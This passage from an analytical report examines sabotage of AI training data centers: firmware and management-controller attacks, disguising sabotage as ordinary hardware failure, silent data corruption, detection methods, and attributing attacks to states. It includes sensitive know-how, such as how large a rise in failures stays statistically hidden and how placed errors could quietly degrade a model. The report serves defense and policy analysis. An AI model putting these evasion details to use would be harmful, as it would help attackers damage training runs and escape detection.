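The defenses that Ji and colleagues propose overlap with the remedies for normal power swings. They recommend batteries or supercapacitors to absorb fast changes, filters to remove the ripples, and checks for workloads that rise and fall together in a suspicious way. An operator who installs rack storage to satisfy the electric utility would therefore also get some protection against this kind of attack.

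### Management controllers and firmware

An intruder who takes over a server's management controller can restart the server and replace its firmware. This is much more dangerous than the controller breaking, which does little immediate harm because the server keeps running without it. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several kinds of weakness in these controllers, including some that give full remote access and some that let an intruder move from the controller into the server's main operating system.

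An intruder with control of a cluster's remote management systems could switch off thousands of servers at once. This would stop the training run without damaging the machines. The operator would have to lock the intruder out before restarting, which might take longer than the restart itself.

Damaged firmware would cause a longer delay. It can keep a server from starting even if every chip in it works, and technicians may have to repair each server by hand. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight in each server has 12,500 servers. If each repair took an hour and 100 technicians were on shift at all times, the job would take about five days. If the servers needed new boards instead, the delay would depend on how quickly the manufacturer could supply thousands of them.

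The main automatic protection is a root of trust, a protected component that checks firmware before the server runs it. Guo and Tomlinson consider this effective against attacks on the low-level software that starts a server. If the server also keeps a protected copy of approved firmware, it may be able to repair itself without a technician. But a root of trust wouldn't stop an intruder from switching servers off, because that is a legitimate command that needs no altered firmware. Operators could defend against this by requiring a second person's approval to switch off a large part of the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions in general, although their main example is the release of a new model. The risk also depends heavily on how well the operator isolates the network that connects the controllers.

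The evidence for this threat is partly inference. Researchers have found flaws in management controllers, and the controllers have their powers by design. But Guo and Tomlinson don't describe a case in which anyone used the controllers to disable a whole AI data center, and the five-day estimate above assumes that the attacker succeeded on every server.

### Chips

Software has few obvious ways to destroy an accelerator. Overheating should trigger the temperature cut-out, and several limits, some of them outside the chip, should prevent excessive power use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a cluster whose engineers limited each GPU to 1,020 watts to keep each rack within its power budget. An intruder might be able to change that setting, but a rack that drew far too much power would trip a breaker, which would stop the rack and probably save the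 chips.

Destroying a few chips wouldn't achieve much, because operators already plan for such losses. Guo and Tomlinson describe a recovery method in which the surviving servers recompute only the work that a failed one lost, so the run doesn't have to go back to a checkpoint. Methods like this can handle scattered failures but not the loss of most of a cluster, so an attacker would need to damage a very large number of chips.

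Guo and Tomlinson cite experimental evidence for one attack on accelerators, which corrupts results but leaves the chip intact. It is a version of Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory until some stored values change. Researchers have shown that it works on GPUs and can make an AI model much less accurate. Guo and Tomlinson add that the firmware and software around accelerators often lack adequate monitoring. Corrupting a chip's output therefore looks more practical for a saboteur than burning the chip out, and it gives the victim less reason to suspect an attack.

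### The claim of a $20,000 attack

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that frontier AI research is vulnerable to sabotage, particularly by China. Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. According to TIME, which saw a redacted version before publication, the report describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. That is by far the longest outage that anyone has publicly claimed a cheap attack could cause. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, $2 billion buys about 53 megawatts of computing equipment, so the site would be small by current standards.

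The brothers also say that national security officials and data center operators told them about a similar attempted attack on a particular component at an AI data center. If it had succeeded, it would have stopped the entire site for months.

Outsiders can't check either claim. The public version of the report blacks out sensitive passages and randomizes the length of the redactions, and TIME's account doesn't name the component or the company, or state that either attack involved software. The $20,000 attack could just as well be physical, and the brothers visited data centers with former special forces operators to assess the sites' security. They may have good grounds for the claims, because they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers and executives of companies that build data centers.

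The length of the outage is the more believable part of the claim. According to TIME, many essential parts come mostly or entirely from China, and many are on back order for several years. A site that lost a large transformer and had no spare could easily wait six months for a replacement. Operators guard against this by duplicating equipment. Ji and colleagues describe two independent power feeds as the usual arrangement at large data centers. An attacker would then have to break something on both feeds. A company with many sites might also be able to take a spare part from another site.

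It is harder to judge whether software alone could break such a part. The Aurora test showed that commands can wreck a generator, but under much easier conditions than a real attacker would face. Harris and Harris may know of a comparable weakness in data center equipment, but if so, it is in the nonpublic part of their report.

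## Could sabotage pass for ordinary hardware failure?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that training runs are non-deterministic, so the same run can come out differently twice, and that their results are hard to predict even without bugs. In its view, this gives "cover to many cyberattacks." Its examples of covert sabotage include making GPUs fail more often and degrading a run so that the finished model is disappointing.

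*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the effectiveness of such sabotage as an open research question, but operators have published enough about their own hardware failures to answer part of it.

### How often large training runs fail

The most detailed public record of interruptions to a large training run is a few years old. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of those stops for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419, about 7.8 a day, were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of them. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Automation handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

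*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this run. That figure matches the rate for all 466 stops, including planned ones, while unexpected stops came about every 3.1 hours. ByteDance's own system kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97 percent of the time.

Counting failures per server makes clusters of different sizes easier to compare. On a later run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, a newer Nvidia chip. The table assumes eight GPUs per server.

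| Cluster | GPUs | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Meta's later run | about 32,000 | about 9 | 2.3 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 80 | 6.4 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

A big cluster will fail often even if its parts are reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure within half an hour. But size doesn't explain why the failure rate per server nearly triples between Meta's 32,000-GPU run and its estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

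### How many extra failures could an attacker hide?

Suppose the operator knows that failures normally occur independently at a rate of 7.76 a day (419 ÷ 54). Over *t* days, the operator would expect 7.76*t* failures, with a standard deviation of √(7.76*t*). Chance alone would produce a count at least three standard deviations too high in only about one in 740 such periods, so a count that high would be a good reason to investigate.

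If sabotage raises the failure rate by a fraction *f*, the expected excess reaches three standard deviations when

7.76 × *f* × *t* = 3 × √(7.76 × *t*), or *t* = 9 ÷ (7.76 × *f*²).

A 20 percent rise in hardware failures takes about 29 days to reach the detection threshold, while a 5 percent rise takes about 464 days, much longer than a normal training run. These are averages, so in each case the operator would have about an even chance of detecting the rise within that time.

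The 5 percent rise is easy to hide because it delays the run so little. If interruptions normally take up 10 percent of the time, 5 percent more of them take up another half a percentage point, and a 65-day run finishes about nine hours late. A 20 percent rise adds about 2 percentage points and delays the run by a day and a half, if nobody stops the attack. The largest rise that would stay under the threshold for all 65 days is about 13 percent, which would delay the run by about one day.

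Sabotage is harder to hide in larger clusters, because random variation in the number of failures shrinks relative to the total as the total grows. At 80 failures a day, a 20 percent rise would stand out in about three days and a 5 percent rise in 45. If failures take up a fifth of training time, as in Meta's fault-tolerant design, the most extra failures an attacker could hide over 65 days would delay the run by about 16 hours.

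Sabotage is also harder to hide because operators sort failures by cause. GPU memory failed 72 times in the Llama 3 run, or 1.3 times a day. If an attacker produced the whole 20 percent rise through memory failures, those failures would more than double, and the change would stand out in about five days instead of 29. Extra cooling failures would be even easier to notice, since cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list. To stay hidden as long as possible, an attacker would have to imitate many kinds of faults in roughly their usual proportions.

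An attacker could slow the chips down instead of stopping them. Hardware also slows down by accident. In what engineers call a gray failure, a part keeps working, but badly, and holds back thousands of training steps. The Llama 3 engineers saw the whole cluster's speed vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. A slowdown of that size might go unnoticed, but even 2 percent would add only about 1.3 days to a 65-day run. The daily cycle is also regular, so an operator could subtract it and check the remaining variation for signs of sabotage.

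Larger slowdowns leave evidence in GPU timing. Meta's diagnostic software looks for GPUs that are consistently the last to be ready to exchange data. In a test with about 1,500 injected faults, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. Those faults made the job hang, though, so the test doesn't show how well the software would find a machine that was only slightly slow.

### When nobody knows the normal rate

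The weakest assumption in the arithmetic above is that the baseline failure rate is known. Operators of a new generation of chips may not have a reliable baseline. The B200 cluster had 17 failures in total, so its failure rate is uncertain by about 24 percent in either direction from chance alone. An operator who built a large cluster of those chips and saw 20 percent more failures than this record predicts would have no reason to be surprised.

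Reliability changes with the hardware in ways that are hard to forecast. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analyzes two and a half years of errors on 1,168 Nvidia GPUs of three types, finds that new error-recovery features made the memory of one generation more resilient. At Meta, faulty GPU computation fell from the main cause of interruptions to the fourth, while failures of devices on the servers' internal data connections rose from a negligible share to 18 percent. Some of those failures came from a firmware bug that stopped storage drives from saving any data. Tampered firmware could produce the same symptom, and most engineers would blame the manufacturer.

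An attack that starts halfway through a run is easier to detect because the operator can compare it with the first half, although that baseline is imperfect. If the tampering starts on the first day, the operator has no clean period for comparison, so the attacker can be much less restrained. Doubling the failure rate from the start would cut productive time from 90 to 80 percent and add about eight days to a 65-day run. The operator might conclude that the new chips were unreliable.

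This is probably the best case for an attacker who relies on extra failures, but an operator losing eight days would want to fix the most common faults whether or not they were deliberate. Meta reduced its GPU faults by working on specific kinds of failure and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. Similar work could end the sabotage without anyone realizing it had happened.

Failures also aren't fully independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. If failures typically came in pairs, the count would vary more by chance, so a 20 percent rise would take 58 days to stand out. But Wan and colleagues say that simultaneous failures of several machines are extremely rare, so an attack that hit many servers at once would look suspicious even if the monthly total were normal.

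### A few expensive failures

An attacker can also slow the recovery from each failure without causing more failures. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs. If every recovery took 20 percent longer, the operator would lose as much time as it would from 20 percent more failures. Meta times each stage of its recoveries, so it should notice a general slowdown. But the time taken by the first training step after a full restart varies widely even without an attack, so some added delay there could go unnoticed.

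An attacker who broke a single part that takes weeks to replace would avoid statistical detection, because one failure can't reveal a trend. But when only three failures in 54 days need significant manual work, engineers will want to know what caused a fourth. The broken part would then have to pass a close examination.

### Errors that don't stop the run

Silent data corruption is the natural fault that most resembles sabotage of a computation. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces it to factory defects, weak parts that fail early, and wear. Some defects produce errors only at certain temperatures or voltages, which makes the errors hard to reproduce. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent corruption. Google expected such an event every week or two when training its first Gemini models (*Gemini*, 2023). One faulty GPU can affect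 the whole model through the shared gradients.

The damage depends heavily on where the error occurs. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation. Flipping a bit in the exponent can turn 3.141 into 3,248, while flipping one of the last bits changes almost nothing. An error in an intermediate result soon disappears, but an error in a gradient can pass into the model's parameters and stay there.

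Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects using the design of Nvidia's H100 chip, then trained models 7,664 times with the resulting errors. Training still worked well when faults were rare, but faults in critical places, or in certain number formats, could make it fail completely even at moderate rates. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that errors in one part of the attention mechanism caused lasting deviations in two models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. The attention mechanism determines how much weight a model gives to each piece of its input.

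A saboteur needs errors large enough to damage the model but small enough to go unnoticed. Very large errors are easy to see. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers traced the jump to a faulty server. Very small, occasional errors may have no lasting effect. Errors between these extremes do seem to exist. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports lasting changes in the parameters as well as brief spikes.

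Nobody has shown publicly that errors of this kind could make a frontier model much worse without being detected, but the research doesn't rule it out. The experiments by Xia and by Altenbernd used models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and Tyagi and colleagues simulated one accidental defect at a time. A saboteur could choose where to put the errors, as the makers of fast16 did, so a model's tolerance of random faults is weak evidence that it would tolerate deliberate ones. The failure counts are less useful to the defender against this attack than against any other.

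### Checking the computation

The defender's main tool is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Non-determinism can complicate this comparison. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up over many steps.

But operators can remove much of this variation. Google used what it called "fully deterministic infrastructure" for Gemini and replayed calculations to find faulty hardware. ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a run by a few steps after changing the code and check that the training curve matches the old one exactly. Meta runs a repeatable training job on individual servers and compares the checkpoints, though this requires turning off some speed optimizations. An ordinary run may not be repeatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but they are wrong if they mean that operators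 can't make it repeatable when they suspect a problem.

Repeating every calculation would double the computing needed, so the practical methods are selective. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious updates and recompute only the latest step, which limited the harm in their experiments. The protection that Xia and colleagues propose adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time, or about 1 to 4.5 days on a 65-day run. An attacker could cause less delay than that through a well-hidden rise in failures, so the protection would be worthwhile only to preserve the model's quality.

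Once the operator knows that some machine is producing errors, it still has to find which one. Wan and colleagues describe a method that tests machines in groups. For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, engineers first rerun a smaller version of the job on groups of four consecutive machines, and the group 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This works well for accidents, which usually involve one faulty machine. If an attacker had tampered with several, the test would not narrow the fault to a single machine, and if the malicious code stayed inactive during the test, every group might pass. Even natural faults can be hard to find, and one at ByteDance took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate.

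Rerunning a computation on another server also fails to reveal sabotage if an attacker has altered the training software on every server, because they would all give the same wrong answer, as with fast16. An operator with a second site could guard against this by installing the software there separately and comparing the two sites' results for the same few hundred training steps, starting from the same checkpoint and data. This would not detect poisoned training data, because both sites would use it.

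Operators can also test the model itself. Meta found some of its silent corruption by evaluating the model during training. Running fixed tests on checkpoints at regular intervals should catch broad damage, and operators can use the results to find the last clean copy. The tests would be less likely to catch damage to an untested skill, or damage that began so early that every checkpoint had it. Still, a well-prepared run is less mysterious than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The Llama 3 engineers saw few sudden jumps in the model's error and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

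These checks are much better at finding a faulty machine than at showing that someone sabotaged it. ByteDance puts quick removal ahead of finding the exact cause because idle GPUs are expensive. In one incident it removed six machines and needed several days of testing to learn that only two were defective. Across 19 large jobs, restarting alone resolved 22.7 percent of failures. Skipping the diagnosis makes sense for accidental faults, but it could easily leave sabotage unexamined. An operator worried about sabotage would have to keep some of the removed machines and their logs, and inspect the machines' firmware before repairing them.

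## How would a victim find out who did it?

An investigation would start with the machines and logs that the operator had kept. The operator would have to establish that there was an attack, then link it to a group of hackers, and then find out whether a government ordered it. An investigation can succeed at one step and stall at the next. In August 2025 an attack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. Goldman, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reported in the New York Times the following June that investigators had settled on a group of Russian hackers but were still examining whether the Kremlin had directed or approved the attack.

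*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on published cases and interviews with investigators to describe how analysts identify attackers. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a technical problem that is either solved or unsolved, and that uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from how an intruder got in to who sent them and why. They also note that victims limit the effort they put into attribution. A company that sees no obvious damage may never look for a culprit, which helps a saboteur whose damage looks accidental.

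### Was it an attack?

Accidents are so much more common than attacks that even a good inquiry will often blame sabotage wrongly. Suppose that saboteurs cause 2 percent of a cluster's unexplained faults. The operator's inquiry recognizes 90 percent of sabotage, but it also reports sabotage in 5 percent of accidents. Out of 10,000 unexplained faults, 200 are sabotage, and the inquiry catches 180 of them. It also raises a false alarm over 490 of the 9,800 accidents. A positive finding is therefore correct only

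180 ÷ (180 + 490) ≈ 27 percent

of the time. If saboteurs caused only 0.2 percent of the faults, it would be correct about 3.5 percent of the time.

These rates are invented, but a cluster that fails every 18 minutes would have this problem. A 65-day run at that rate would have 5,200 failures. If a fifth of them stayed unexplained, investigators would report sabotage about 70 times and be wrong about 50 times. A second inquiry based on different evidence would help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 87 percent of the faults that both inquiries attributed to sabotage would be actual sabotage. A second inquiry based on the same logs would mostly repeat the original mistakes.

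Finding malicious code is much stronger evidence, because a defective chip doesn't produce a program that imitates chip defects. Security teams scan for what Rid and Buchanan call indicators of compromise, such as a network address that known hackers have used, a file that matches known malware, or a familiar sequence of actions. A match shows that someone got in, but the operator still has to show that the intruder caused the fault.

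That connection can be wrong even when the suspect did break in. Jaguar Land Rover had at least two intrusions in the summer of 2025. In June, a Jordanian hacker who sold access to company networks published one of its internal addresses. The company updated its software and rebuilt an important server, but Goldman and colleagues found that the Russian hackers were already inside and waiting. Anyone who blamed the Jordanian for the August shutdown would have been wrong.

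Intruders also break things by accident. Rid and Buchanan point out that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or a blunder by someone exploring the network. A spy trying to copy a model could likewise crash a training run, and the operator might mistake the theft for sabotage.

The opposite mistake is to miss an attack. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, give Stuxnet as an example. The Iranians didn't find the worm themselves. European researchers eventually uncovered it because it had spread to computers worldwide. Outsiders couldn't find malicious code this way if it never left one company's cluster.

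### Which group?

Hackers tend to reuse what they have already built or rented, so a server seen in an earlier case may link the two operations. Code can also link them if it is rare enough. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's makers had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two programs shared important modules that were not widely available.

An attacker's habits can also help identify them, though less reliably. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Their malware checked for instructions on weekdays during Shanghai business hours, except at lunchtime. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the file names and encryption keys of a spying program, and thought only a native speaker would have used it. But anyone could fake these clues by working Shanghai hours or looking up Spanish slang.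 Rid and Buchanan say investigators mostly use working hours to support a theory they already hold.

The most convincing published evidence has usually come from attackers' mistakes. One leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on the software that hid his location before he logged in to a chat system that the FBI was watching. Rid and Buchanan argue that an attacker who wants to stay anonymous has to avoid every such mistake, which reverses the common saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

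Sabotage may leave fewer of these clues than theft. A thief has to send the stolen data somewhere, so there is a destination to trace. Stuxnet and fast16 had their instructions built in and could do damage without sending anything out. Someone investigating such an attack would have only the code, the method of entry and the choice of target.

But sabotage takes more specific knowledge, and investigators can ask who had it. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no private group and few governments had the knowledge and test equipment to make Stuxnet. An attack that depended on the quirks of one company's training software would similarly point to someone who had stolen the software or worked with it. In the few known cases of sabotage of industrial control systems, the culprit was most often an insider. The second step could therefore lead to an employee instead of a hacker group, and the operator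 would then have to find out whether anyone had recruited that person.

### Which government?

A group of hackers is often just a label analysts give to a set of similar intrusions, and security companies sort the intrusions differently. Linking the label to a government usually takes evidence from outside the victim's network.

Rid and Buchanan describe how the security company CrowdStrike used public sources to link a series of intrusions to a Chinese army unit. A researcher had noticed that someone using the name "cpyy" was involved in the intrusions. Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, who had posted photographs online, some in an album labeled "office." Military hats and a distinctive building in the pictures led the researcher to the unit's headquarters in Shanghai.

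Governments can draw on much more than the evidence on a victim's computers. When hackers broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities in the late 1990s, investigators combined the traces on the computers with intercepted communications and informants. They also checked old satellite photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company whose cluster failed could examine its own machines as well as anyone, but it would probably need an intelligence agency's help to identify the attacker.

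The word "ordered" is also too narrow, because a government might direct hackers, pay them, tip them off, or merely decline to arrest them. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that many criminal hackers live in countries that shield them from foreign police and sometimes influence what they do. One former US government contractor told Goldman and colleagues that Russia gives its hackers *krysha*, or a "roof," much as corrupt policemen once protected the New York mafia. Russian intelligence has used at least one such gang, Evil Corp, for attacks and espionage against NATO countries, according to British, American and Australian police. This history makes Russian involvement in the Jaguar Land Rover attack plausible, but it can't show who decided on the attack.

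Investigators' expectations can influence whom they blame. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials tracing an attack to a few Shia activists in their own country and assuming that Iran was behind it, although the evidence implicates only the activists. An American company could easily trace an attack to a Chinese engineer and assume, without further evidence, that the Chinese government was behind it.

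Doubts compound at each step. Suppose an investigator is 87 percent sure that a fault was sabotage, 80 percent sure which group did it if it was sabotage, and 80 percent sure that a particular government gave the order if that group did it. The probability that all three conclusions are right is 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 56 percent. But later evidence can reduce earlier doubts. If the investigator finds code that only one country's military has used before, an accident is much less likely.

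### Private confidence and public proof

Microsoft had been tracking the hackers who attacked Jaguar Land Rover and told the company who they were within days. The public learned this about nine months later from anonymous sources. Proof that can be published is harder to get than a private identification, and RAND and the security company Irregular take the same view in a 2026 research agenda. Publishing the best evidence may expose an informant or an intercepted phone line.

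Rid and Buchanan contrast two American attempts to attribute cyberattacks publicly. In a 2012 speech, the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack that had disabled 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. Newspapers took this as an accusation, but he had given no evidence. The 2014 indictment of Chinese army officers named individuals, victims and dates. It still contained little technical proof, and a private security company had published more about the same army unit 15 months earlier.

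Some argue that governments should generally publish more of what they find about attacks. Outside experts can then check and extend the analysis, as they did with Stuxnet, and other companies can look for the same intruder in their own networks. But publishing can also harm the investigation by alerting the intruder. The operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying program, took it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. A victim still collecting evidence would lose whatever it had not yet found.

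An AI company would have a further reason to keep quiet. To convince outsiders that someone had corrupted its training run, it might have to show how the run worked, what the results should have been and how the intruder got past its defenses. Those details would interest competitors and other attackers. The company could share them privately with a government, but then the public would have to trust the government's word.

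### How long attribution has taken

The record of four well-known operations shows how much depends on whether the victim notices.

| Operation | Start | When outsiders learned of it | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | about 2005 | April 2026 | none official |
| Stuxnet | 2007 | 2010 | press reports implicated Israel by January 2011 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | at once | Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018 |
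| Jaguar Land Rover | August 2025 | within days | press reports named Russian hackers in June 2026; any government role unresolved |

The victims of NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, knew immediately that they had been attacked. So did Jaguar Land Rover, and public attribution took less than a year in both cases. Stuxnet and fast16 hid their effects, and most of the delay in attributing them came before any outsider knew there was an attack to investigate. Within months of researchers publishing Stuxnet's code, suspicion fell on the United States and Israel. SecurityWeek now states as fact that they created it, although this rests on journalists' reporting, not an official admission.

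fast16 shows that disclosure doesn't always settle the matter. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* gives the dates. SentinelOne described the malware on April 23, 2026, and Symantec and Albright identified its purpose on May 16. So it took about three weeks to work out what fast16 did, but nobody has established who made it. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) declined to comment, and the Israeli military did not reply, according to Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*.

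The clues point toward the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that a leaked collection of NSA hacking tools mentioned fast16. The agency's list marked it "nothing to see here," according to Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover*. The NSA may have wanted its staff to leave the program alone, either because it was the agency's own or because it was an ally's. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that it is almost certainly the work of a state and "probably US in origin." Reversemode thinks Stuxnet's makers were probably responsible and traces their knowledge of uranium to the Manhattan Project. That would fit the United States best, but other nuclear powers have studied the same physics.

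Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that the victim of an overt attack on a training cluster might privately know the culprit before a 65-day run was due to finish, and that a public accusation would come much later. After a covert attack, the company might have retired the model before anyone looked for a culprit.

### False flags

Attackers can also plant evidence against someone else. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses to frame North Korea, a natural suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues also cite a case in which Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the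 Middle East.

American officials saw through the Olympic deception within the year, but a false flag can still work if the victim acts before discovering it. A government in a hurry can also choose the wrong target when no one is trying to deceive it. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into its military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department suspected Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

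A claim of responsibility is weak evidence. A collective calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters took credit for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and the press believed it at first. Investigators doubted it because hackers associated with the collective usually tricked employees into letting them in and then demanded a ransom. The intruders at Jaguar Land Rover had exploited old equipment and never asked for money.

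The public account of the 2026 supermarket attacks is just as confused. About a week after pro-Russian groups claimed the second wave, *Trail of Iran's fridge hackers traced to US equipment* (Tahir, 2026) linked the hackers in the French case to Iran and to a group called Shahid Kaveh, which had attacked energy and water systems in the United States. Both accounts could be right if different hackers carried out the two waves. But a government that had retaliated against Russia because of the pro-Russian groups' claims might have punished the wrong country.

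### Why one aggressive suspect emboldens the others

Attribution errors weaken deterrence by punishment. Baliga and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that these errors also link the suspects to one another, even if the suspects have never communicated.

In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets a chance to attack at a time. The attacker gains *x* from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a signal, meaning everything its investigators have found, and uses it to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty. Retaliating against a suspect is worth *y* to the defender if the suspect is guilty and *y* − 1, which is a loss, if the suspect is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is one quarter, the defender has to be more than 75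 percent sure.

A potential attacker compares *x* with the extra risk of retaliation that an attack would bring. For each possible signal, that extra risk is

(probability of the signal if it attacks − probability if nobody attacks) × probability of retaliation after the signal,

and the attacker adds these up over all the signals. False alarms shrink the first term. A state that might face retaliation for an accident anyway has less to lose from a real attack.

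How much a defender suspects each possible attacker depends on how often the others attack. If one suspect starts attacking more often, the defender has more reason to blame it for any given attack and less reason to blame the others. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. This effect is limited, because if every suspect attacked twice as often, none would look less guilty than before.

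One of the paper's examples shows how better detection can set off this process. Iran is the defender, with *y* at one quarter, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In each period, either Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can, or neither can, each with a one-third chance. Iran misses a third of all attacks. When it detects an Israeli attack, the evidence always points to Israel. When it detects a Saudi attack, the evidence points to Saudi Arabia half the time and to Israel otherwise.

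At first, the evidence is good enough for Iran to retaliate against whichever rival it points to. Iran is 76 percent sure when it points to Israel and certain when it points to Saudi Arabia. The threat of retaliation deters both rivals from attacks that would gain them little. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent, so the chance of an attack in any period is about 43 percent.

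Now Iran improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is no longer conclusive. If both countries behaved as before, Saudi Arabia would be guilty in only 38 percent of the cases where the evidence pointed to it, so Iran stops retaliating in those cases. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less confident in evidence that points to Israel and stops retaliating there too. Despite its better sensors, Iran now deters neither country, so both attack whenever they can and the chance of an attack rises to 67 percent.

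The paper's numbers were chosen to make the effect visible, and better detection often strengthens deterrence. In the model, it always does so if the defender can correctly identify who was behind the newly detected attacks, or if the improvement doesn't change how well the defender can tell the suspects apart. Reducing false alarms also always strengthens deterrence. This suggests that the operator of a training cluster should work on telling sabotage from accidents before installing more sensitive alarms. A 27 percent chance that an attack happened at all could not justify retaliation under the 75 percent rule, however good the evidence about the suspects.

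Evidence that proves guilt can also lead to more attacks, because its absence raises doubts. In a second example, the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers. Then it discovers a piece of code that only North Koreans use. Finding the code proves their guilt, but investigators find it in only a quarter of attacks. When they don't, they wonder whether the alarm was false, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

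The model also predicts that an attacker using a false flag will pose as a country that attacks often and that the defender can easily detect and identify, since the defender will readily believe the evidence. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why the United States was reluctant to retaliate for intrusions it had traced to China, whose reputation made it an attractive disguise. Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the 2000s, could have been the work of the Chinese government, Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

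A government therefore can't deal with its rivals one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. The paper recommends that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should threaten the attackers most likely to be deterred, who may not be the most aggressive. The defender may even do better by promising to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

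The model assumes that potential attackers know how good the defender's investigators are, but real intelligence agencies try to hide this. It also assumes that a defender who is sure of the culprit always wants to retaliate, which ignores the fear of starting a wider conflict. The model is best at showing which way a change in the evidence pushes each side, and it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be for any real group of rivals.

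### How AI adds suspects

Investigators often narrow the list of suspects by asking who had the skill to carry out an attack, as Rid and Buchanan do with Stuxnet. This reasoning gets weaker as AI models give more people that skill. Suppose only two states could have carried out an attack, and the evidence makes one four times as likely as the other to be guilty. The main suspect is then 80 percent likely to be guilty. If AI makes four more groups capable of the attack, and each is as likely to be guilty as the second state, that probability falls to 4 in 9, or 44 percent. A defender who needed 75 percent certainty would no longer act, even though the evidence against the main suspect hasn't changed.

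Some of the new suspects would not be states, since Lohn's categories of attacker also include criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. A thrill seeker has no government to threaten, and terrorists may not care about being threatened.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test new models for hacking skills. But a high score on attacking software would be weak evidence that a model could help someone attack cooling or power equipment, because the attacker would also need to know how the particular site was set up.

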